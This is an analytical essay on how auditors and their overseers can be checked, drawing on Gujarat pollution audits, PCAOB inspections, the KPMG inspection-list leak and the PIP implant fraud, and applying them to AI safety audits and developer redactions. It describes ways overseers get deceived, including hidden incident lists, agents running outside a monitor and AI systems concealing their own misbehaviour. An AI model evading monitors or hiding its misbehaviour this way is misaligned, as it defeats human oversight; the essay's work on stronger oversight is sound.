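Checking auditors has worked in at least one field. In a randomised experiment in India, pollution auditors reported far fewer false results under a reform that included surprise repeats of their measurements. There is much more evidence from financial auditing, but none of it is as clear. In one case, however, financial auditors cheated the inspectors, and in another, a supervised auditor in the medical device industry missed a fraud for years.

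### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting plants to submit an outside audit every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater, and reports to the state regulator. The rules for auditors were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for an inaccurate report.

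In practice, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all thought the audit reports unreliable, according to *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees to do properly at a typical plant, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

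Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 plants. They randomly chose about half of the plants to follow new rules. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings were closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

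Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise back-checks at plants still under the old rules. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors also reported levels between 75% and 100% of the limit for 73% of plants, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range. Many auditors seem to have simply written down a number that would pass without looking too good.

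Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the reform changed what auditors did and did not just attract more honest ones. Some false reporting continued, since particle readings at the reformed plants still bunched just below the limit, though much less than before.

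About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which seldom closed a plant or cut off its power unless pollution was many times the limit, so the other plants had little to fear from an honest report. The 0.21 estimate also depends a good deal on a few very dirty plants. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings roughly halves it, although the researchers give good reasons to think those readings were real.

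### What the back-checks contributed

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the back-checks, because every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once. There were too few plants to test each change separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that the changes would have worked alone. An auditor who faces back-checks but still depends on plants for work has a reason to stay lenient. An auditor who is paid more but not checked can easily keep the extra money without doing better work. And an auditor assigned at random still won't take the measurements if the fee doesn't cover their cost.

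The evidence on the individual parts is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, auditors' pollution readings at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else that changed that month could have caused the rise, but it was large and coincided with the new pay. They also found tentative signs that back-checks improved accuracy on their own. Audit firms reported more accurately at plants under the old rules soon after engineers had back-checked one of their clients, presumably because the firms realised that nobody was exempt.

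The back-checks were a form of re-performance, in which engineers went to the plant and measured again. An inspector who had only read the auditor's paperwork might have found nothing wrong, since an invented reading of 140, just under the limit of 150, looks the same as a real one. The experiment is therefore good evidence for repeating part of an auditor's work, but not much evidence about reading the auditor's records.

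According to 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version with random assignment, a fixed fee and rechecks by academic auditors in 2012, and put it into practice in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* also credits the experiment for the change. The permanent scheme may work less well than the trial, which lasted only two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers could start colluding with auditors if they had more time.

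### When accountants reviewed each other

Before the PCAOB began its inspections, American accounting firms reviewed one another. Every three years, a firm with clients listed on US exchanges had to let reviewers interview its staff and read a sample of its working papers. The reviewers then published an opinion, which could be clean, unmodified with some weaknesses, modified or, in the worst cases, adverse. The firm could choose another audit firm as its reviewer, and critics called the system "you scratch my back, I'll scratch yours", although two firms could not review each other.

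Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The credibility of self-regulation*, tested whether clients responded to the reviewers' opinions. They collected 1,001 reviews from 1997 to 2003 and counted the listed clients that each reviewed firm gained and lost over the next year. In 914 of these, a single rival firm did the review. Firms with a clean opinion gained a net 3.5%, and firms with a modified or adverse one lost a net 6.8%. Firms whose opinions fell in between barely changed.

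Two findings from Hilary and Lennox suggest that the reviews told clients something new, and that clients didn't leave the bad firms simply because they already knew the firms were bad. There was no pattern of clients leaving these firms in the year before the opinions came out, and clients reacted only to weaknesses that they couldn't have seen for themselves.

That doesn't mean the reviews were accurate. About three-quarters of the firms had no net change in clients. The data contain only one review per firm, so they cannot show whether a firm improved between reviews. The study also left out Arthur Andersen. Deloitte gave Andersen a clean opinion in December 2001, while the accounting scandal at Andersen's client Enron was unfolding and shortly before Andersen admitted shredding Enron documents.

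In *Auditing the auditors*, Lennox and Pittman (2010) found evidence supporting the critics. Audit firms were significantly more likely to change reviewers after a modified or adverse opinion, which suggests they were looking for a more lenient reviewer. After the PCAOB started its own inspections, the firms with the worst past reviews were the most likely to leave the peer review programme.

The PCAOB removed audit firms' choice of reviewer by picking the inspectors itself. But Lennox and Pittman found that clients did not respond to its reports. Across 545 early reports, which listed 731 weaknesses in total, the number of weaknesses did not predict whether a firm gained or lost clients. Clients had responded to the older peer reviews, and Lennox and Pittman attributed the difference to what the reports contained. Peer reviewers published an overall grade and their criticisms of the firm's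 quality control, and clients had responded mainly to these. The PCAOB gives no grade and at first keeps such criticisms private.

The more independent overseer therefore told the public less, but it may still have improved audits more, because a firm can fix a problem that its clients never hear about. Studies of the overseers' accuracy are also mixed. Lennox and Pittman describe one that used an insurer's records and found that firms with poor peer reviews overworked their staff and took on riskier clients. Another study they describe found that the PCAOB's reports of accounting violations were associated with lower-quality earnings figures at the firms' clients, but found no such link for peer reviews.

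### Whether inspections changed the audits

Researchers study the effect of PCAOB inspections through comparisons that arose by accident, because they have no experiment like the one in Gujarat. For many years, China and some other countries did not let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and reported serious weaknesses in its internal controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. The two groups had not differed in these ways before the inspections began.

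This is decent evidence that the prospect of inspection changes behaviour. But governments, not researchers, decided who could be inspected, and a country that lets in foreign inspectors may have been tightening other rules at the same time. An increase in warnings also doesn't necessarily mean the warnings are better, because an auditor that fears inspection can protect itself by warning about every client.

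*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) partly addresses that last worry. It found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm went on to issue more adverse opinions on its clients' controls, including more to companies whose accounts turned out to be wrong, where such opinions were warranted. Audit fees also rose, which is consistent with the firms doing more work.

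*Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) used the fact that the inspection regime reached different companies at different times to study its effect on investors. Share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected earnings after a company's auditor came under the regime, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. This is compatible with what Lennox and Pittman found, since the existence of an inspector may make investors trust audits more even if they learn nothing useful from any particular report.

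Together, these studies make it fairly likely that inspections improved American audits. The size of the improvement is less certain, because each study measures a sign of quality that an auditor could also produce by being more cautious.

### Why deficiency rates do not show a trend

The PCAOB's own figures look like a simpler way to find out. The table gives the share of inspected audits by the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

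| Year of inspection | Deficient audits at the Big Four |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

The 2025 rates ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, did far worse, at 34% and 33%. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that in a separate programme for the auditors of brokerage firms, inspectors found faults in 66% of the audits they selected.

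The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects by risk, so a change in the mix can move the deficiency rate even if audit quality stays the same. The large rise in the Big Four's rate after 2020, and its sharp fall in a single year, may therefore not reflect equally large changes in the quality of their audits. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits a year, of which 100 are risky. If 40% of the risky audits and 5% of the others are deficient, the true rate is 8.5%. If inspectors pick 50 risky audits and 14 ordinary ones, they will find about 32% deficient. If they pick 20 risky and 44 ordinary ones the next year, they will find about 16%, even though the firm's audits are no better than before.

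The rate also depends on how hard the inspectors look and what they count as serious. If they recorded only four in ten of the deficiencies they would have recorded a year earlier, a rate of 20% would fall to 8% even if the audits hadn't changed.

Something similar may have happened in 2025. The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Canadian Accountant reported that the PCAOB's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%. Its penalties against auditors fell by half, according to Bloomberg Tax's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The CLS Blue Sky Blog post argues that a more lenient regulator is at least as plausible an explanation as better audits. It notes that the PCAOB dated all four of the previous year's reports on the same day, but spread the latest ones over nine weeks and dated EY's last. EY had also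 improved the most, from 28% to 5%. The post suggests that one or more firms may have persuaded the board to drop findings, but admits that this is speculation about a confidential process.

The post calculates that chance alone would produce a fall as large as the Big Four's about one time in 14,000. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation treats both years' audits as random draws from the same kind of pool, so the fall could still reflect easier selections or more lenient inspectors rather than better audits. The post also calls a rate of 8% improbable because the trend since 2022 pointed to about 17%. This argument is less convincing because the trend rests on three points and leaves out 2020, when the rate was 12% according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*.

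The high rates at BDO and Grant Thornton suggest that the regulator had not become lenient with every firm, though it may have become lenient with the biggest ones. The firms may also have actually improved. They had strong reasons to, and the rate had already fallen the year before, a drop the PCAOB credited to its own efforts. Another problem with the rate is that auditors and the PCAOB both look better when it falls, so neither has much reason to question a drop.

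Reporting a random sample separately would remove the effect of selection, but the inspectors could still become more lenient. To check for this, an overseer could give its current inspectors a few old files each year without telling them the original findings. If they passed files that an earlier team had failed, inspections would have become more lenient.

### The leak to KPMG

A firm can also improve its inspection results by finding out which audits will be inspected. KPMG had done badly in earlier inspections and was under pressure to improve. Between 2015 and 2017, senior people at the firm obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect. Some of the lists came through former PCAOB employees whom KPMG had hired and who still had a contact there. After signing its opinions on the listed audits, the firm reviewed the working papers and revised some of them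 to reduce the chance that inspectors would find fault.

Someone inside KPMG reported this in early 2017, and the firm told the authorities. The inspectors had not uncovered it. In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle with the SEC, which also found that KPMG auditors had shared answers to internal training exams and that some had tampered with a server to lower the pass mark. The settlement also required KPMG to review its ethics and integrity controls and have an independent consultant check that review.

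This is a serious weakness for any overseer that relies on files, because inspectors who read a revised file see a better audit than the one investors relied on. The simplest defence is probably to copy every file on the day the auditor signs, including those nobody plans to inspect. A leaked list would then be much less useful, because the auditor could no longer change what the inspectors will read. The overseer could also bar its former staff from joining an auditor for a year or two, but this is harder in a field where few people have the skills.

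### The PIP breast implants

In the KPMG case the auditor deceived its overseer, whereas Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, deceived its auditor. PIP had approval to use medical-grade silicone but filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. Several hundred thousand women around the world received PIP implants. After reports of ruptured implants increased, the French regulator inspected the factory in March 2010 and took the product off the market. A French court later convicted PIP's founder of fraud.

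During those years TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company, audited PIP's quality system as its notified body under European law. German authorities supervised TÜV Rheinland's work. The company visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit, which gave PIP time to hide the industrial gel. It never examined PIP's business records or ordered tests of the implants. One patient who sued argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough of the approved silicone.

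The rules did not clearly require TÜV Rheinland to do more. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to find out. French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. An overseer who checked the company's files against the rules of the time might well have approved them.

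In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years. It also introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other member states help examine a notified body, so that the body's home authority is no longer the only judge. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation made unannounced audits compulsory at least once every five years and required notified bodies to test product samples. These changes address the way PIP cheated. It is much harder to say whether they have made devices safer, because they applied across the EU and left no group under the old rules for comparison.

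### How far the results carry over to AI

Comparisons between industries do little to settle this question. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares auditing in nine high-risk settings, including aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and financial accounts. It finds that government bodies tend to do more of the auditing where the risks are more serious and a few firms dominate the market. However, the researchers state that they did not measure whether any of these systems work, so the fact that nuclear regulators do something is a weak reason for an AI overseer to copy it.

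The best evidence comes from Gujarat, where the problem was auditors' honesty. The auditors knew how to measure particles in a chimney, but many chose not to. AI auditors may be willing to report flaws but unable to find them. In the sabotage study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors with no reason to be lenient still missed most of the planted flaws. Back-checks and independent pay would probably make AI auditors more willing to report what they find, but there is no reason to expect these measures to make them better at finding flaws.

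Back-checks also worked because the engineers measured the same pollutants at the same spot a few days later, which made the second reading a fair test of the first. In an AI audit, the monitor may have changed before the second check, and some controls may have no single right verdict. Back-checks should work best for narrow, factual parts of an audit, such as whether a particular alert reached staff or whether a particular attack succeeded against a frozen copy of the system.

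Random assignment would also need to change for AI developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as an auditor of an AI developer clearly would. But long assignments give the auditor and the developer time to grow close, and with only a handful of qualified auditors, a random draw would often pick the same one again.

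The findings on peer review depend on clients wanting a good auditor. Hilary and Lennox assume that companies benefit from a credible audit because it lowers their cost of raising money. Some AI developers may have a similar motive if investors, insurers or large customers start to read the audits. Others may want the cheapest audit that satisfies the law, and a bad grade from an overseer could even attract them to an auditor. An overseer that publishes grades should therefore check whether developers move to auditors with better or worse grades. The contrast with the PCAOB's reports still suggests that readers would learn more from an overall judgement and criticism of how the auditor runs its work than from a list of defects in audits of unnamed clients.

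Inspections in accounting also rest on detailed standards. When inspectors told a firm that its audits of internal controls were deficient, the firm could look up what it should have done. AI auditing has few such rules, so an early overseer would have to set its standards partly through its findings. Auditors could reasonably object that it was judging them by rules that did not exist when they did the work. The PIP case suggests that an overseer could also settle too early on rules that are easy to check.

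The small number of AI audits makes it hard to learn whether oversight is working. Duflo and colleagues had more than 13,000 pollution readings from two years of audit reports. Suppose an AI overseer's inspections cut the share of deficient audits in half, from 26% to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with an ordinary statistical test, a researcher would need about 145 audits from before the change and 145 from after. At 12 audits a year, collecting each set would take about 12 years.

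Judging oversight by counting disasters would take even longer. If good oversight cut the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from about 82% to 90%, so a decade without one would be likely either way. The researchers in Gujarat could sample the wastewater and see that it was cleaner, but there is no comparable way to measure catastrophes that were prevented.

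The two failures apply to AI more easily than the averages do, because they show what can go wrong regardless of how often it does. An AI overseer would recruit from the same small group of experts as the auditors, and that kind of overlap is how the lists reached KPMG. Inspecting every audit would leave no list of targets to leak, but advance notice of which parts the inspectors would read could be just as valuable. A developer that knows when the auditor will arrive can also hide problems beforehand, as PIP did. Auditors could compare what a developer says with records it keeps for other reasons, like PIP's silicone invoices. For example, agents that run outside the monitor still use computing power, so they should appear in the company's records of how it allocates that power.

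An AI overseer could also copy the design of the Gujarat experiment on a small scale. If each of 12 audits covered 20 controls, the overseer could tell the auditors in advance that a random half of the 240 controls might be back-checked, and later recheck a sample from both halves. A higher error rate in the half without the warning would be evidence that the threat of a back-check made auditors more careful. The comparison would probably work well only once. In Gujarat, audit firms became more accurate even under the old rules after a surprise back-check, and AI auditors would learn just as quickly that the overseer might check anything.

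## How much can an overseer see when the developer's systems are secret?

An overseer normally learns about a developer only from the auditor's file, and secrecy can leave that file incomplete. The developer may withhold evidence from the auditor, and the auditor's contract may forbid it to show the overseer the evidence it did receive. The overseer may also be unable to publish what it found.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a clear recent example of a published conclusion that outsiders cannot check. Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and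 it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed what it could not discuss, and wrote that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious argument against publishing the evidence, but a much weaker one against showing it to an overseer that keeps it confidential.

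### What the developer withholds from the auditor

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement with METR in which it claims narrower rights to redact. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. So it gives evaluators deep access and lets them publish evidence and conclusions on the public's behalf.

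CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Clubic, a French technology site, reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risk levels, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions, only in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR can say publicly that it thinks the redactions go too far, as long as it does not reveal what they cover.

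Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is setting up three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluator in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic grants | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly challenge redactions | None named |
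| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

METR's right to object gives Anthropic a reason not to redact too much, since a public complaint would be embarrassing. But readers could not tell who was right. The wording of the categories also matters, because a category as broad as "training information" could cover much of what Anthropic removed from the November report.

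METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries that the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, but Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share it, after internal approval, if the stakes justify doing so. Without customer data, an auditor cannot check whether staff correctly judged an alert about a customer's conversation. Without the architecture, it may have to take the developer's word that a new model still reasons in text that a monitor can read.

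The exclusion for legal material could come to cover more documents. Companies often have lawyers commission the investigation of a data breach, partly so that the report is privileged. A developer that did this after every incident could withhold its most candid internal accounts from the auditor without breaking the agreement. An overseer should therefore ask how many documents the developer withheld as privileged and what they were about, which it can learn without reading them.

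Anthropic set its terms after difficult talks with evaluators. Reuters, citing people familiar with the discussions, reported in a story carried by The Indian Express that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, weeks after both had endorsed editorial independence. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed. Anthropic replied that the report did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications. But it said it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators.

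OpenAI told Reuters that it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. It has also said that developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing, and that assessors should control their findings. It is unclear from the reported position whether OpenAI would let an evaluator call a redaction excessive, which is the part of Anthropic's terms that an overseer would find most useful.

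The developers have good reasons for some of this caution. An evaluator who works inside one company and then inside a competitor could carry secrets between them without meaning to. Outside organisations can also be easier to hack than the developers. METR (2026) reports that attackers probed its infrastructure in May 2026, and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake.

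Some of the proposed safeguards would damage the audit. Reuters reports that the companies discussed having their employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. An engineer is less likely to admit to a problem while a manager listens, which is presumably why METR has asked for private interviews with staff. A ban on working at two developers would be hard to apply in a field with so few auditors. Charnock and colleagues list other options that seem less harmful, such as keeping evaluators away from operations unrelated to the assessment, limiting what they can take off site, and making them wait before they join a competitor. They also want the developer to grant further requests for information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and to tell the evaluator that reason.

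An auditor may also hold back without being asked to. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI commented on it. They say that nothing important to their conclusions was removed apart from OpenAI's redactions. But they also say that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting were affected by not wanting to deter developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. An auditor whose access depends on goodwill will feel the same pressure even if its contract gives it full editorial control, and a log of the developer's redactions would not show the effect. An overseer would have to compare the drafts and ask the auditor's staff about them.

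### Whether the auditor may open its file

METR keeps developers' secrets even from most of its own staff. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, according to METR (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it under a codename. After the March test of Anthropic's monitoring, Anthropic received the full 26-page report, and METR (2026) says that only some of METR's staff received a redacted version. Under the October terms, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

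These are sensible precautions, but they mean that an auditor's own quality reviewers may be unable to read the file. An outside overseer is in a worse position, because technology companies typically forbid the firms they work with to share confidential information with others without consent. Unless the contract makes an exception for overseers, an auditor that showed its file to one could be in breach.

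The auditor and the developer could give the overseer access by naming it in their contract as a permitted reader before the audit starts. The permission should cover the whole audit file, including drafts, correspondence and requests for access. But a developer that objects can hire an auditor who doesn't ask for this permission.

A legal duty removes that choice. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an accounting firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit companies listed in the United States, and it must agree to produce documents when the PCAOB asks. The Act also requires the PCAOB to keep what it collects in inspections confidential, and people who sue an audit firm cannot obtain the material from the PCAOB. A law for AI audits would need both the duty to produce documents and the protection for them, because developers would have reason to resist sharing files if a competitor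 could obtain them by suing the overseer or filing a freedom-of-information request.

Where the material is too sensitive to leave the developer's premises, inspectors could use a reading room. They would read it on a computer that cannot copy or send anything, and take out only notes that both sides have checked for secrets. This reduces the risk of theft, but the developer should not control the room alone. If it can see which documents the inspectors open and for how long, it can work out what they suspect. It could also object to any note that looks critical. The auditor or a neutral custodian could run the computer instead, and the developer could be allowed to check the notes only for technical secrets.

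The overseer also has to decide which inspectors to let in. It could vet their finances and former employers, forbid them to own shares in AI companies, and make them wait a year or two before working for a developer. But an overseer that inspects every auditor would still hold every developer's secrets, which would make it a very attractive target. To avoid this, it could assign a separate team of inspectors to each developer. With six developers and four inspectors each, it would need 24 people with rare skills, and nobody on those teams could compare how two auditors handled the same problem. A better compromise may be to let a few senior staff see the auditors' methods in every file, with the developers' technical details removed.

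### The Chinese audit files

The PCAOB had a similar problem in China. For more than a decade, the Chinese authorities did not let it inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in the United States, saying that the working papers might contain state secrets. Chinese law also restricted the firms from giving papers to foreign regulators. In 2012 the SEC brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the largest accounting networks for withholding papers in fraud investigations. Four of them settled in 2015 for $500,000 each, but the settlements did not allow routine inspections.

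Congress then put pressure on the audited companies through the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row. In August 2022, the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Under the agreement, the PCAOB could itself choose which firms and audits to inspect, read the complete working papers, keep the information it needed, and question the firms' staff. Inspectors could view some especially sensitive details, such as personal data, but not copy them.

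More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn testing whether the agreement worked. In December 2022, the PCAOB declared that it had obtained complete access for the first time. The following May, it published its findings on two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. The inspectors examined four audits at each firm and found that all four at KPMG Huazhen and three at PwC lacked sufficient evidence for the auditor's opinion.

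Seven of the eight audits were deficient, a far higher share than the 26% that inspectors found at the Big Four in the United States in 2022. Eight audits, chosen partly by risk, are too few to give a rate for Chinese audits in general, and the PCAOB said that high rates are common when it first inspects a firm. But both firms belonged to international networks whose American members the PCAOB inspected every year, and investors could learn little from the firms' names about audits that no American inspector had been able to read.

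The agreement on sensitive details probably made the deal easier to accept, but similar arrangements had been possible for years. The main change was that Chinese companies stood to lose access to American investors. An AI overseer would need comparable leverage. A state that requires annual audits, as Illinois will from 2028, could refuse to count any audit whose file the overseer may not read. The White House accord provides no such leverage, because a developer that kept an overseer from reading its auditor's file would face no penalty.

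Leverage can also drive companies away. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited reasons such as cost and low trading volumes, but many observers suspected that Beijing did not want American inspectors to read their audit files. Similarly, if only released products had to be audited, an AI developer might keep its most sensitive system for internal use, where some of the most serious risks arise.

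### Publishing findings about a handful of developers

An overseer that has read the file still has to tell the public something. The PCAOB leaves out the client's name, which keeps the client anonymous because US exchanges list thousands of companies and a large accounting firm has many clients in most industries.

Suppose six AI developers use three auditors, and each auditor has two clients. If the overseer criticises an audit and names the auditor, only two developers could be the client. The one whose audit wasn't criticised will usually recognise that the description doesn't fit its own, so it learns that the client was its competitor, while the public has to guess. A date or a detail about the system could reveal the client to everyone else. Until then, people have equal reason to suspect both developers, though the other one's audit may have been good.

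The overseer could publish only totals, such as "one of this year's 12 audits was materially deficient". Readers then wouldn't know which audit's conclusion to distrust, which is a serious loss, and the anonymity would give developers very little protection. The overseer would probably do better to name both the auditor and the developer and leave out the technical details.

In such a notice, the overseer could state its decision, the claim that lacks support, the general kind of gap, and whether people should still rely on the auditor's published report. For the auditor that dropped 20 attacks from its results, the overseer could say that the evidence did not support a detection rate of 90%, and describe the type of attack once the developer had fixed the monitor. The overseer should set a deadline for publishing that description, perhaps the 90 days that security researchers often allow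 for software flaws, or the developer could hold it back by never finishing the repair. The overseer would also have to explain each time that a deficient audit does not mean the developer is unsafe. Some readers will still think it does, so some developers will fight the finding.

An overseer that has read everything can also judge whether a public version gives a fair impression. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of Anthropic's report, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models in July were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private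 version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the real figure was above two. If Brinsa's account is right, the public version was not false, but it would have left readers more certain than Anthropic was. An overseer could say so without revealing any of the data behind the estimate.

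An overseer should check omissions as well as redactions, because readers can see that text has been redacted but can't tell when a developer has never mentioned a result. In its March sabotage review, METR (2026) judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria after reading the full text. But for Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not assess whether Anthropic had been right to leave out non-public evidence.

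Publishing the evidence, where possible, is better than any of this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can then judge the evaluators for themselves, which makes it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator such as METR was not lying, but would not have to rely on its judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra, who was one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, says their report came fairly close to this standard, although it left out the code and the instructions they gave their analysis agents.

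The November report fell well short of it, and an overseer's approval would have been a partial substitute. If 20 of 100 audits reach a conclusion that their evidence does not support, and an overseer catches half of these without rejecting any sound audits, then 10 of the 90 audits it accepts are unsupported. A reader's risk of relying on an unsupported audit falls from 20% to about 11%, but the reader now depends on the overseer's judgement and cannot check that either.

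### When the developer hid the evidence

Everything so far assumes that the important evidence reached the auditor. If the developer hid it, an overseer with full access to the file and complete freedom to publish could still approve a false conclusion.

Suppose a developer keeps a register of incidents in which its internal agents broke a rule. It gives the auditor all 40 entries from the past six months. The auditor traces every entry to the original logs, confirms that staff investigated each incident within the company's deadline, and interviews eight engineers. It reports that the developer investigates its incidents promptly. The developer has not mentioned that a team working on an unreleased model keeps its own list of nine more incidents, three of them severe. Nobody has investigated any of the nine.

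An inspector who reads this file will find 40 well-documented cases, no refused requests and no suspicious changes between drafts. The inspector can still notice that the auditor started from the register, a weakness because doing so can show only that the recorded incidents were handled well. To find missing incidents, an auditor has to start from another record and check whether its events appear in the register. Financial auditors test in both directions, checking whether recorded items are real and whether any are missing.

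The auditor's chance of finding a session on the hidden list depends heavily on which other record it samples. Suppose the developer's systems stopped 3,000 agent sessions during those six months, including the nine on the hidden list. If the auditor draws 60 of these at random, it has only about a 17% chance of picking any of the nine. But if security staff stopped 200 sessions by hand, and all nine are among them, a random sample of 60 has about a 96% chance of including at least one.

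The auditor made a claim about all incidents but never tested whether the register was complete, so the overseer can find the audit deficient without knowing that the second list exists. Finding such gaps is probably the most useful thing a file review can do about hidden evidence. A determined developer could still remove the nine sessions from the other record too, and the overseer could then be right to accept an audit with a false conclusion.

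This can happen even if the developer is honest, because managers may not know about the second list. In its November assessment, METR had unusually wide access and Anthropic's cooperation, yet its view of what might slow down Anthropic's progress changed several times as it received more detailed information. AI systems could also cover up their own misbehaviour, as METR warned in October, and a developer they had fooled would unknowingly pass on incomplete logs.

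### Testing the remedies

A log of refused requests does not help in this case, because the auditor never asked for the second list. It would help if the auditor had to start every audit with a broad written request, such as one for every record, anywhere in the company, of an agent breaking a rule. The developer would then have to hand over the list, refuse, or give a false answer. A refusal would go into the log, and a false answer could be used against the developer if the truth came out.

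A senior executive could also sign a statement that the records are complete. Financial auditors already require such a statement from a company's managers. The signature is weak evidence that nothing is missing, since a dishonest executive would sign anyway. But it gives an honest executive a reason to ask every team what records it has, which might well have uncovered a list that managers did not know about.

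Kalkar and colleagues propose accepting "insufficient evidence" as a valid result, which helps when the auditor knows what it could not see. If the auditor had asked for the record of stopped sessions and the developer had refused, the auditor could have reported that staff handled all 40 registered incidents promptly, but that it could not establish whether the register was complete.

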